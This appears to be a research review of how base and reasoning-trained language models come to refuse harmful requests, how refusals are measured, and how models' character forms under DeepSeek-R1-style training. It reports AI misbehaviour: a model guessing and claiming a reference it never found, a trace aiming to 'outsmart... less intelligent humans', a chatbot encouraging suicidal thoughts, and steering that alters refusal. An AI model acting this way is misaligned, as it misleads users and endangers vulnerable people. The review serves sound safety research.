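A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined chat-tuned models, whose prompts end with a few template markers after the user's last word. At the user's last word, the models' internal activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful, but at the end of the prompt it grouped them by whether the model was about to refuse. Harmful requests that a model answered looked like other harmful requests at the user's last word, but like harmless ones by the end of the prompt.

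The researchers then altered the activity and asked the models whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Pushing the activity in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it in the direction associated with refusal usually left the answer at "No", although the same push makes models refuse ordinary requests.

It is less clear how well a base model already recognizes harmful requests. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity. The classifiers distinguished malicious inputs from normal ones with nearly 100% accuracy, and did about as well on models without safety training. However, *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2024) plotted the internal activity of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B and found that harmful and benign prompts were well separated in the aligned versions but mixed together in the unaligned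 ones.

Both results could be right, because a classifier can find a consistent difference that is too small to see in a plot. A classifier can also succeed by detecting the topic, since malicious inputs mention weapons and hacking more often than normal ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven base models already distinguished five moral categories internally, and that chat tuning altered this structure but didn't create it. That supports an origin in pretraining, but a model that can tell moral categories apart may not be able to recognize a harmful request.

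### How testers count refusals

The simplest way to detect refusals is to look for stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They warn that this detects memorized refusals but doesn't check whether the reply makes sense or contains anything harmful, so they also had another model classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

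Phrase matching can also misclassify inability as refusal. The phrase list in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes "I don't" and "I'm unable to", so a reply that begins "I don't know how" counts as a refusal.

AI judges avoid some of these mistakes but make others. StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful prompts, has a judge rate each reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula:

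score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under the judge's instructions, printed in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a reply with no relevant content counts as a refusal, so nonsense gets a score of zero, as a polite refusal does.

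HarmBench, another benchmark, comes with a classifier that checks replies for harmful content instead of refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) prints the classifier's rules, which count a reply only if it is an unambiguous example of the harmful behavior and exclude vague or very short replies.

The table applies the three methods to some invented replies to a harmful request.

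| Reply | Phrase matching | StrongREJECT judge | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal | Not harmful |
| "I don't know what that means." | Refusal | Refusal | Not harmful |
| "That would hurt people." | Not a refusal | Refusal | Not harmful |
| Nonsense, or the request repeated | Not a refusal | Refusal | Not harmful |
| An apology, then real help | Refusal | Probably not a refusal | Harmful |

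None of the methods reliably distinguishes a model that refuses from one that can't answer. Testing the model on harmless requests as well helps, because a model that can't answer will usually fail on those too. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes XSTest as containing 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones.

Reasoning models are even harder to score. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found phrase matching less reliable for them. The StrongREJECT judge in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* received only the final answer, not the chain of thought. R1-Zero tended to leave its explanation out of the final answer, so such a judge could miss harmful details in its reasoning.

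### Refusals by untuned base models

Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models develop refusal only during fine-tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this claim in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), using the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark and always took the most likely next token. They counted the replies that began with common refusal phrases and checked the count by reading the replies.

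On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The gap between 48% and 3% suggests that the base models were not simply bad at answering, because then they should have failed on harmless requests too.

Kissane and colleagues presented each instruction as a user's turn and ended the prompt where the assistant's turn begins. Qwen's base model could use the company's own chat template, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers adjusted the template. For LLaMA, they removed the introductory description of a helpful assistant so it wouldn't influence the result. They caution that small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a base model's replies, and that the exact rates therefore deserve little weight.

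Other base models refused less often. Du and colleagues found that the base model Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of 100 harmful requests from another set, AdvBench, and 1% of 100 harmless ones. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), an OLMo base model rarely refused 60 AdvBench prompts, while every later version refused nearly all of them. A participant in the online discussion of Kissane and colleagues' work reported a 13% refusal rate for Pythia-12B, an older open model.

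| Base model | Harmful requests refused by base version | Harmful requests refused by chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, averaged | 48% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 98% |
| Pythia-12B | 13% | Not tested |
| OLMo | Few | Nearly all |

The differences between rows may come as much from the prompts as from the models. Comparisons within each row are more reliable, and in every row chat tuning greatly increased refusal. Even so, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the chat-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests.

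Chat tuning seems partly to strengthen a tendency to refuse that the base model already has. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models, subtracting the average internal activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and found a direction that controls refusal. Kissane and colleagues took this direction from chat models and added it to the activity of the matching base models, which then refused more than 88% of harmful requests. They conclude that chat tuning reinforces an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma.

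Du and colleagues tried the transfer the other way, from base model to chat model, and it mostly failed. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B refused 75% of harmless requests when they added its own refusal direction, but only 9% when they added the base model's. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the figures were 68% and 27%. So the base models can respond to the chat models' direction, but chat tuning has also changed how the models produce refusals. Arditi and colleagues note that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, in which case the transfer would partly concern recognizing harm.

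### Where base-model refusals come from

These models may have learned to refuse from chatbot text in their pretraining data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chat model's. To test this explanation, Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1, whose web data all predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests.

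LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, whereas Vicuna, a chat model made from it, gave long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 also sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the base model's own refusal direction, it often produced what they call "incompetent refusals", in which it claimed not to understand or not to be able to help. Some of its refusals without this change may also have been of this kind, so the figure of about half may overstate how often it refused because a request was harmful.

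Commenters also questioned whether Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense. One suspected that their developers had given them some safety tuning before release. Another pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text written by its predecessor, Qwen 1.5, so Qwen 1.5 might have had similar data. Google had also filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove unsafe text. This commenter guessed that filtering explained more of the refusals than chatbot text did, but could not explain LLaMA 1's refusals this way. Kissane and colleagues agreed that the lack of transparency about Qwen and Gemma limited their study.

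Pythia is a useful test because its training data, the Pile, is public and predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests under a plain "User" and "Assistant" prompt, and often wrote nonsense. It refused 100% with Vicuna's introduction, which describes a chat with an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Many of these were incompetent refusals, so the 100% doesn't measure how often the model declined because of harm. But changing the prompt alone made refusal wording far more common in a model that could not have learned it from ChatGPT.

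A third explanation is that the word "Assistant" suggests a speaker who sometimes refuses requests. Assistants in ordinary writing turn down improper requests, and one commenter expected a base model to write a "henchman" as much less scrupulous. This explanation fits the evidence that base models take cues from the role in a prompt, although nobody in the discussion tested the commenter's prediction.

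If chatbot text is the main source of refusals, R1-Zero could have inherited them from V3-Base, whose training data included web pages containing OpenAI answers. If the assistant role matters most, the R1 template might encourage refusal by describing a conversation with an Assistant, or discourage it by stating that the Assistant solves the question.

### Putting safety into pretraining

Experiments that change the pretraining data can test some of these explanations. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on ordinary web data and on data they had altered for safety. The altered data included harmful web text rewritten to explain its dangers, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and educational articles on why certain behavior is wrong.

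Researchers tested the base models before any chat tuning by rewriting harmful requests as unfinished text for the models to continue. The standard model produced harmful continuations 44% of the time, and the model with safety data in its pretraining did so 11% of the time. The standard model's other continuations were not necessarily refusals. The test shows that pretraining data can greatly change how a base model responds to such text, and that a base model can learn refusals from examples before any tuning. A zero-RL model made from such a base model would not have learned those refusals from reward.

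Filtering alone did not reduce compliance with harmful requests when Maini and colleagues compared several data mixes. They tested the models after chat-tuning them on data that included safety examples and then fine-tuning them on grade-school mathematics. The model trained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for one trained only on the safest text. Adding the rewritten text to the safe text lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral articles lowered it to 20.0%. This is some evidence against filtering as the main cause of base-model refusals, but it is indirect because of the later tuning.

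A model trained on filtered data can also work out harmful answers from harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and trained 135-million-parameter models on text about it. They removed every statement of how to cause a harmful effect but kept descriptions of side effects. They then taught the model to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it further on harmless data, after which it gave harmful answers to 43.2% of harmful requests. Removing all mention of harmful effects almost eliminated harmful answers, largely by making the model unable to answer, but it also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

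The same study trained larger models on real web text, with and without short safety judgments inserted throughout. After supervised fine-tuning, each complied with almost no direct harmful requests. These results can't show how the base models would have behaved, because fine-tuning on refusals was enough to hide any difference between them on direct requests.

### What training on mathematics does to refusal

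Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems treats a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a base model refuses 3% of these problems, the rate Kissane and colleagues found for harmless requests. A group of 16 answers would then contain at least one refusal about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), and GRPO would make refusal less likely whenever another answer in the group was correct. This training therefore discourages the model from refusing mathematics problems, and it never rewards the model for refusing other requests.

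Reinforcement learning from a base model could make the model either more or less likely to help with harmful requests. If the model becomes reluctant to refuse in general, that might extend to harmful requests, and better writing might turn its failed attempts to answer them into usable help. But if training makes the model more reliable at playing the assistant it learned about in pretraining, it might also refuse more, as that assistant would.

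Cho and colleagues argue mathematically that safety should survive this kind of training. For a given request x, let g(r) be the chance that a way of answering r earns the reward, and s(r) the chance that it is safe. If training penalizes drift from the starting model with strength β, the ideal result is

p_trained(r | x) = p_start(r | x) × w(r) / Z(x), with w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that earn more reward get a larger weight w and become more common. The average change in safety is

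change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with the covariance and the mean taken over the starting model's answers. If safe answers are no more or less likely to earn the reward than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. A harmful request has no correct answer to reward, so every reply to it has the same weight and the formula predicts no change.

This argument treats each request separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on mathematics improved replies to chat requests that were never in the training data, so it could change replies to harmful requests too. The penalty also gives R1-Zero less protection, because DeepSeek kept updating the reference copy.

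Cho and colleagues ran the most direct published test of zero-RL models. They conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leaves safety nearly unchanged, but three of their six trained models started from chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. Results from those three can show whether existing safety training survives reinforcement learning, but they can't show whether refusal appears without safety training.

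Two of the others are zero-RL models from SimpleRL-Zoo. Cho and colleagues gave them 1,418 unsafe prompts from five sets and used the HarmBench classifier to measure the share of harmful replies. The last row combines the five sets, weighting each by its number of prompts.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5-7B base | After mathematics | Chat-tuned | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
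| BeaverTails, mixed harms (1,000) | 26.1% | 28.2% | 14.3% | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Hate speech (178) | 15.7% | 16.9% | 10.1% | 41.6% | 30.9% |
| Controversial topics (40) | 15.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 39.7% |
| Physical safety (100) | 45.0% | 55.0% | 27.0% | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| Harmful questions (100) | 29.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 52.0% | 48.6% |
| All prompts | 26.0% | 28.6% | 14.5% | 59.8% | 51.1% |

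Mathematics training made little difference to how often the general Qwen model gave harmful replies. The 10-point rise on physical safety could be chance, since there were only 100 prompts. The trained model still gave harmful replies about twice as often as the chat-tuned version. Mathematics training had closed most of the gap between the same base and chat-tuned models in Bhaskar and colleagues' chat tests, but it closed none of the gap on harmful requests.

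The mathematics version of Qwen started out much worse and improved, but this may not mean that it learned to refuse. Cho and colleagues also used a second evaluator, which rates harm from 0 to 4, and the model's average rating on BeaverTails hardly changed, from 2.90 to 2.86. The HarmBench classifier does not count vague replies as harmful, so some of the improvement could come from vaguer replies. Counting refusals would settle this, but Cho and colleagues measured only harmful output.

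The models also differed more than the overall claim of little change suggests. After training, the harmful rate fell by an average of 3.2 points across all six, but it fell by about 9 and 20 points in the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rose by about 1 to 4 points in the other four. Those four include all three chat-tuned models.

The wording of the prompt may also affect whether a model refuses. Cho and colleagues placed "Let's think step by step" after the Assistant label, as in their training prompt, which could lead a model to work on a request instead of refusing it. When they tried another template on one of their own models, the harmfulness scores changed.

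No results on HarmBench, StrongREJECT or XSTest appear to exist for R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero or Olmo 3 RL-Zero, so their refusal of harmful requests is still unmeasured. The Qwen results are weak evidence about R1-Zero in particular, because R1-Zero's base model was much less inclined to answer questions and its training run was far longer.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 can't stand in for R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 is about as safe as other leading models on most benchmarks but does much worse on HarmBench, a gap DeepSeek attributes to questions about intellectual property. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found broader problems on HarmBench. R1 gave harmful responses to 58.8% of requests for misinformation and to many requests about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons. In some categories, it was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3.

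None of this shows how R1-Zero would behave. R1's safety reward should have made it refuse more than R1-Zero, but fine-tuning on reasoning examples can have the opposite effect. Cho and colleagues tested two models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on such examples, and their rates of harmful responses averaged about 25 points higher than the original model's. R1 could therefore be safer or less safe than R1-Zero, so its scores don't set an upper or lower limit on R1-Zero's.

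The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 has a similar problem, because V3 is chat-tuned. Researchers could instead give V3-Base and R1-Zero the same harmful and harmless requests under the R1 template, and read the chains of thought as well as the answers. This would show whether training changed how often the model refused or only how well it could answer.

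## The character the model presents

If the word "Assistant" suggests a speaker who sometimes refuses requests, it may also suggest a name, a manner and an account of what the speaker is. Chat training teaches these traits through examples, but R1-Zero was trained on problems that don't specify them.

### Why a base model has no single character

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because their values stay the same and their behavior changes predictably with the situation. A base model has no persona in this sense. It learned from a huge number of speakers, and inferring who is speaking helps it predict text, so it continues each text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing. It may continue a question about planets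 in a very different voice in a textbook than in a forum quarrel.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a common way of picturing this, in which the model averages over possible characters:

p(next words | text) = Σ p(c | text) × p(next words | text, c)

where the sum runs over characters c. Some characters are much more likely than others, and a template works by changing those probabilities.

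One test suggests that the Assistant's preferences are missing at this stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a coin flip that decides whether the assistant gets a harmful or a harmless task. The base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 treats the coin as fair, but the chat-trained version gives substantially more probability to whichever side leads to the harmless task, as if the Assistant's preferences could affect the coin. In Olmo 3, this bias appeared during preference tuning of the ordinary chat version but never during training of the reasoning version. The reasoning version's training ended with reinforcement learning, largely on checkable rewards, which didn't produce the preference in that model. The test is narrow, though, and a model that treats the coin as fair could still have a consistent manner.

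As with language mixing, a reward for correctness favors one character over another only if that character is right more often. A patient tutor would become more common than a joking forum poster only if it solved more problems. Training does not systematically favor a tutor who would claim to be human over one who would claim to be ChatGPT, or the reverse, as long as they are equally good at algebra.

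Developers train the model's self-description separately. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data included 290 prompts about identity, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists "self-cognition" among the types of examples used to train R1. If R1 gives its own name correctly, that is not evidence that R1-Zero would, because R1-Zero had no such examples and its base model was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. Direct tests of how zero-RL models describe themselves are hard to find, and most evidence about their character consists of excerpts from their reasoning.

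### The "aha moment" before and after training

In the most famous of these excerpts, R1-Zero interrupts its algebra to announce an "aha moment". DeepSeek comments that the model had learned to rethink in "an anthropomorphic tone", and connects the moment with a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait". The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek also doubled the length limit at step 8,200, and responses then became much longer, so part of the later increase may just reflect longer text.

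The tone was there before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also looked for self-reflection in V3-Base's answers to their 500 questions, using a keyword search and a language model to check each other, and found a fair amount. In one response, V3-Base writes "Aha!" when it finds a trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it breaks off a calculation, writes "awkward silence" between asterisks, and continues, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

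V3-Base had no chat tuning or reinforcement learning, so it must have picked up this way of writing in pretraining, probably from chat logs or forum posts, where people write such asides. Earlier studies had made the same point about the base models behind open copies of R1-Zero, but hadn't tested R1-Zero's own base. Reinforcement learning made second thoughts more frequent and may have made them more useful on hard problems, but V3-Base already expressed them in the same way.

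That voice is also less typical of R1-Zero than the excerpt suggests. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". R1-Zero probably picked up its habit from mathematical text, since mathematicians write "we" in proofs. R1 writes "I" because DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational first person, which users tend to find more engaging. R1's chatty, self-doubting manner is therefore a poor guide to how R1-Zero writes. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering.

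### Swearing and self-praise in Ring

The reasoning of Ring-2.5-1T-Zero is much more colorful. Tang and colleagues collected cases where the model calls a possible slip a "brain fart", writes "shit" on finding an error, proposes to "fudge" something, or praises its own work with "genius" and "nailed it". They say remarks like these are frequent on complex problems, but they don't count them.

The model's praise for its own ideas is a poor guide to their quality. Under the heading "Genius Idea", it proposes to clear a 100-by-100 chessboard in two moves by flipping the first row and then the first column, which leaves the other 9,801 squares unchanged. In another case it can't make sense of a question about vector fields and decides to "wing it and go with 2". The reasoning is undignified, but it shows that the answer was a guess, which a user who saw only the final answer probably wouldn't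 learn.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these habits from internet forums and other records of people thinking aloud. V3-Base's awkward silence is consistent with this. Swearing could then survive training like any other harmless habit that appears in correct solutions. But Tang and colleagues did not report searching the pretraining data for such remarks or counting them in the base model's output, so their explanation is still a hypothesis. It also fits badly with their introduction, which lists the human-like tone among behaviors that training arrived at as "optimal mathematical solutions", because swearing learned from forums need not be optimal for anything.

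### Context anxiety

Tang and colleagues attribute another of Ring's habits to the reward instead. They report that the model sometimes abandons a long argument and guesses as it nears its perceived length limit, a behavior they call "context anxiety".

In their example, the question is how many triangles there are in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal drawn. The model starts counting, runs into difficulty, mentions "the time I've invested" and guesses 20, having counted only the smallest triangles. It then writes that it has found a reference to a similar problem that supports the guess, although Tang and colleagues describe no search tool. The correct answer is 110. Each triangle is formed by one of the 11 horizontal lines, one of the 11 vertical lines and the diagonal. There are 121 pairs of horizontal and vertical lines, but 11 of them cross on the diagonal and form no triangle.

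According to Tang and colleagues, a response that hits the length limit gets no reward because it lacks the required ending, whereas a finished guess has some chance of being right. The incentive to guess looks even stronger under their published formula, because a wrong answer in the right format still earns the format reward. Suppose that 12 of 16 answers to a very hard problem hit the limit and score 0, while the other 4 stop early with wrong guesses and score 1. Each wrong guess then has an advantage of about +1.73, the same as a correct answer gets when 4 in 16 are correct and all use the right format. Training would therefore encourage guessing on such a problem even if no guess were ever right.

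This explains how the habit could spread, but the published case doesn't show that the length limit caused it. The model mentions time and ambiguity but not tokens, and the excerpt doesn't show how much of the limit it had used. People who run short of time in an exam also guess, and the model may have learned the pattern from their writing. Neither explanation requires the model to feel anxious, and comparing how often it guesses under short and long limits would help distinguish them.

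### The Absolute Zero trace

The most alarming excerpt comes from a much smaller model. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, without any outside problems. A single model writes programming puzzles and then solves them, and running the code in Python shows whether the puzzles are valid and the solutions correct. The training used the R1 template and no supervised fine-tuning, so it is a form of zero RL. At step 132 of the Llama run, the model's reasoning for a puzzle it was about to write included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

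Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such training still needs human oversight. They don't discuss what the model had been asked to do, but their published prompts make the sentence look less sinister. The instructions for writing this kind of puzzle ask for code that takes deep reasoning to work out, describe the result as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", and say that the puzzle will be judged partly on how hard it is to predict. The reward points the same way. If the model solves its own puzzle in a share s of its attempts, the reward for writing the puzzle is

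reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A valid puzzle earns 0.75 if the model solves it a quarter of the time and 0.25 if the model solves it three quarters of the time.

The model was instructed to write hard puzzles and rewarded for writing them, and it wrote that it aimed to outsmart the solvers. The excerpt opens by calling for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function", which reads like an exaggerated copy of the instructions, as a base model might well produce. But the remark about "less intelligent humans" goes beyond anything in the prompt or the reward.

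Zhao and colleagues say that the Llama model "occasionally" produced worrying reasoning and that they saw "several instances", but they print only this one and give no rate. The run had produced about 50,000 responses by then, at 384 per step. This example shows that a Llama model trained this way can write such a sentence, but not whether training made the sentence more likely or whether the model pursues such an aim across responses. To find out, someone would have to give the model the same prompt many times before and after training, and then try prompts that don't ask for difficulty.

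### Tests of stability

All of these remarks come from the reasoning of trained models, except for the two passages from V3-Base. Ring did give the wrong count of triangles as its answer, but that was an ordinary mistake, not odd behavior toward a user. R1-Zero's final answers to mathematics problems were bare results, which can show little character of any kind. This evidence doesn't show how either model would sound in a conversation.

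The excerpts don't show instability either. A writer who swears at every mistake has a consistent manner. A character is unstable if its manner or self-description changes when it shouldn't, and detecting that takes repeated tests with different prompts.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It assigned different personas to released models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and measured how much their accuracy on checkable tasks changed. Accuracy varied least in models trained with verifiable rewards. But this training can also make a model worse at staying in its assigned character.

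All of these models had been through ordinary post-training, and the families differ in many other ways. Most of the Qwen3 models had also learned by imitating larger ones, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so the result is only a hint about zero RL. It suggests that rewarding correctness may make a model pay less attention to the character it is assigned. That might keep a distracting prompt from hurting its mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model has a steady character of its own.

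Even full chat training only partly stabilizes a model's character. *The Assistant Axis* tracked the internal activity of chat-tuned models during conversations. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models close to their usual character, while emotional disclosures and questions about their own workings drew them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. R1-Zero was trained only on bounded tasks, so it could look steady in mathematics and still behave unpredictably in the conversations that make chat-tuned models drift.

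A model's ability to recognize its own writing may be another sign that it has a settled character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that post-trained models can tell when they are the ones producing a text, while base models can't, and interprets this as recognizing the Assistant's style. It is hard to predict whether a zero-RL model would have this ability, because it has trained on millions of its own answers, but that training didn't aim at a particular character.

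### The case for a cooperative default

The template plausibly determines most of the model's character already. If the most likely continuation of a transcript in that format is a cooperative reply, the model would be cooperative from the start, and the odd remarks in its reasoning would be exceptions.

Research on base models gives this view some support. *The Assistant Axis* had chat models play 275 roles, from editors to ghosts, and identified the main dimensions along which their internal activity differed between roles. The most important dimension ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to characters like analysts and reviewers, with the default Assistant close to the analysts and reviewers. The base version of Gemma 2 27B showed nearly identical main dimensions when it processed the chat version's transcripts. Pretraining had apparently already organized characters by how much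 they resemble an assistant.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) cites similar findings for traits such as sycophancy, whose internal directions emerge early in pretraining and still work after post-training. It also summarizes the "persona selection model" of Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them. If so, scoring R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers in the Assistant's role may have helped select its character, because a careful helper probably gets more problems right than a trickster.

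But the Gemma comparison used text that the chat version had written, so it shows that the base model can tell characters apart but not which one it would adopt under a plain template. The same researchers also pushed a base model's activity toward the Assistant, which is a much stronger intervention than adding a label. Selection may not fully explain an assistant's character either. *Story Imprinting* found that assistants can absorb arbitrary quirks from human characters in stories, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger, and these quirks are unlikely to belong to any coherent character from pretraining.

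The argument is stronger for cooperation than for identity. The template probably produces a cooperative speaker most of the time, and chat scores improved after mathematics training, which suggests that zero RL makes such a speaker more reliable, at least in Qwen models. But pushing base models toward the Assistant produced mostly human helpers, such as consultants and coaches, so a zero-RL model could be consistently helpful and still tell a user that it is a person.

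## Supplying the missing norms with examples or with a different reward

R1-Zero's training included neither example conversations nor a reward for good conduct, and either gap could explain why the model lacks certain assistant norms. If the missing reward is the cause, a reward for good replies should be enough to teach a model these norms, whereas if the missing examples are the cause, it should need sample conversations.

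DeepSeek used examples and new rewards in turn when it made R1, and published scores for each stage. Bhaskar and colleagues tried each method separately on the same base models, which gives a cleaner comparison.

### DeepSeek's four stages

*DeepSeek-R1* names the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it |
|---|---|
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of solutions in a conversational style |
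| Dev2 | Trained Dev1 by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and a consistent language |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on about 805,000 mixed examples |
| R1 | Trained Dev3 by reinforcement learning, adding preference and safety rewards near the end |

The examples for Dev1 came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones, and used simple rules to remove repetition and mixed languages. People then rewrote some of the reasoning, a language model imitated their rewrites to produce more, and people checked the results. The examples therefore taught Dev1 how to present reasoning that R1-Zero had already found.

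For Dev3, DeepSeek took about 600,000 correct solutions from the model that had just finished reinforcement learning. It threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. In its guidelines for the reasoning in these examples, DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and attention to needs the user hadn't stated. Most examples had only one exchange, and DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

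The table gives each model's scores on the instruction and chat tests and on two mathematics contests. CNMO is a Chinese national contest for high-school students.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
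| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

Dev1 scored 25.1 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval, about two thirds of the difference between R1-Zero and R1. Its training examples were solutions to reasoning problems, not demonstrations of how to obey word limits. This fits the earlier finding by Hewitt and colleagues that imitating good responses to one narrow task can teach a model to follow instructions in general.

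However, the examples added only about 13 of the 25.1 points. DeepSeek trained Dev1 from V3-Base, not from R1-Zero, and V3-Base already scored 58.6 on IFEval. R1-Zero's training had apparently lowered that score by 12 points. By contrast, all ten SimpleRL-Zoo models improved with training, but none of their base models had started above 24.6. DeepSeek may also have prompted V3-Base differently for this test.

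If the drop is real, R1-Zero's habit of giving bare results may explain it. A single number can't satisfy a request for three paragraphs, and R1-Zero's training gave it no reason to write more. In that case, the reward weakened the base model's existing ability to follow instructions.

### What happened to reasoning along the way

Dev1 scored 59.0 on AIME, compared with 77.9 for R1-Zero, and DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Dev1 had never been through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, so the gap does not reflect damage to R1-Zero's reasoning. V3-Base scored 15.6 at the start of that training, so a few thousand examples seem to have produced most of the improvement that R1-Zero needed millions of its own answers to make.

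Reinforcement learning on reasoning then raised the AIME score by 15 points in Dev2, but chat scores changed less. IFEval rose by 0.3 points and AlpacaEval 2 by 5.7, while ArenaHard fell by 3.8. This fits the earlier evidence that training on mathematics does little for chat once a model has learned how to reply, as Dev1 had from its examples.

R1's loss on AIME was temporary, but it finished 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points below on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5 against 75.8). These gaps could mean that training R1 to behave better as an assistant reduced its reasoning ability, but they don't establish it, because a contest has few problems and the two models' training differed in many ways. DeepSeek itself suggests that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human ways of thinking would limit.

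The extra stages that turned the base model into an assistant took less than half as much computing as training R1-Zero, although they also depended on R1-Zero for their first examples. DeepSeek reports about 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for training R1.

### How DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness and safety

The last stage of training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general requests and the preference reward only in the final 400. Between Dev3 and R1, AlpacaEval 2 rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while AIME rose by only 1.7. The earlier reasoning stage had barely changed the chat scores, so most of the gains in chat scores probably came from the preference reward.

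The helpfulness reward came from a model that DeepSeek trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. The preferences came from another AI model, V3, rather than from people. DeepSeek showed V3 each pair four times, shuffled which response came first, and averaged the results. It kept only the pairs with a clear preference. It also made sure that the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model wouldn't favor replies just for being long.

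DeepSeek instructed V3 to write its own answer first, then judge which response was more helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek took the format of these instructions from ArenaHard, one of the benchmarks in the table. ArenaHard uses a different judge, but R1 was still trained with a reward model that learned from judgments made under very similar instructions. R1's 16.7-point gain on ArenaHard is therefore weaker evidence of general helpfulness than it looks. The 5.2-point gain on IFEval doesn't have this problem, since a program checks the replies.

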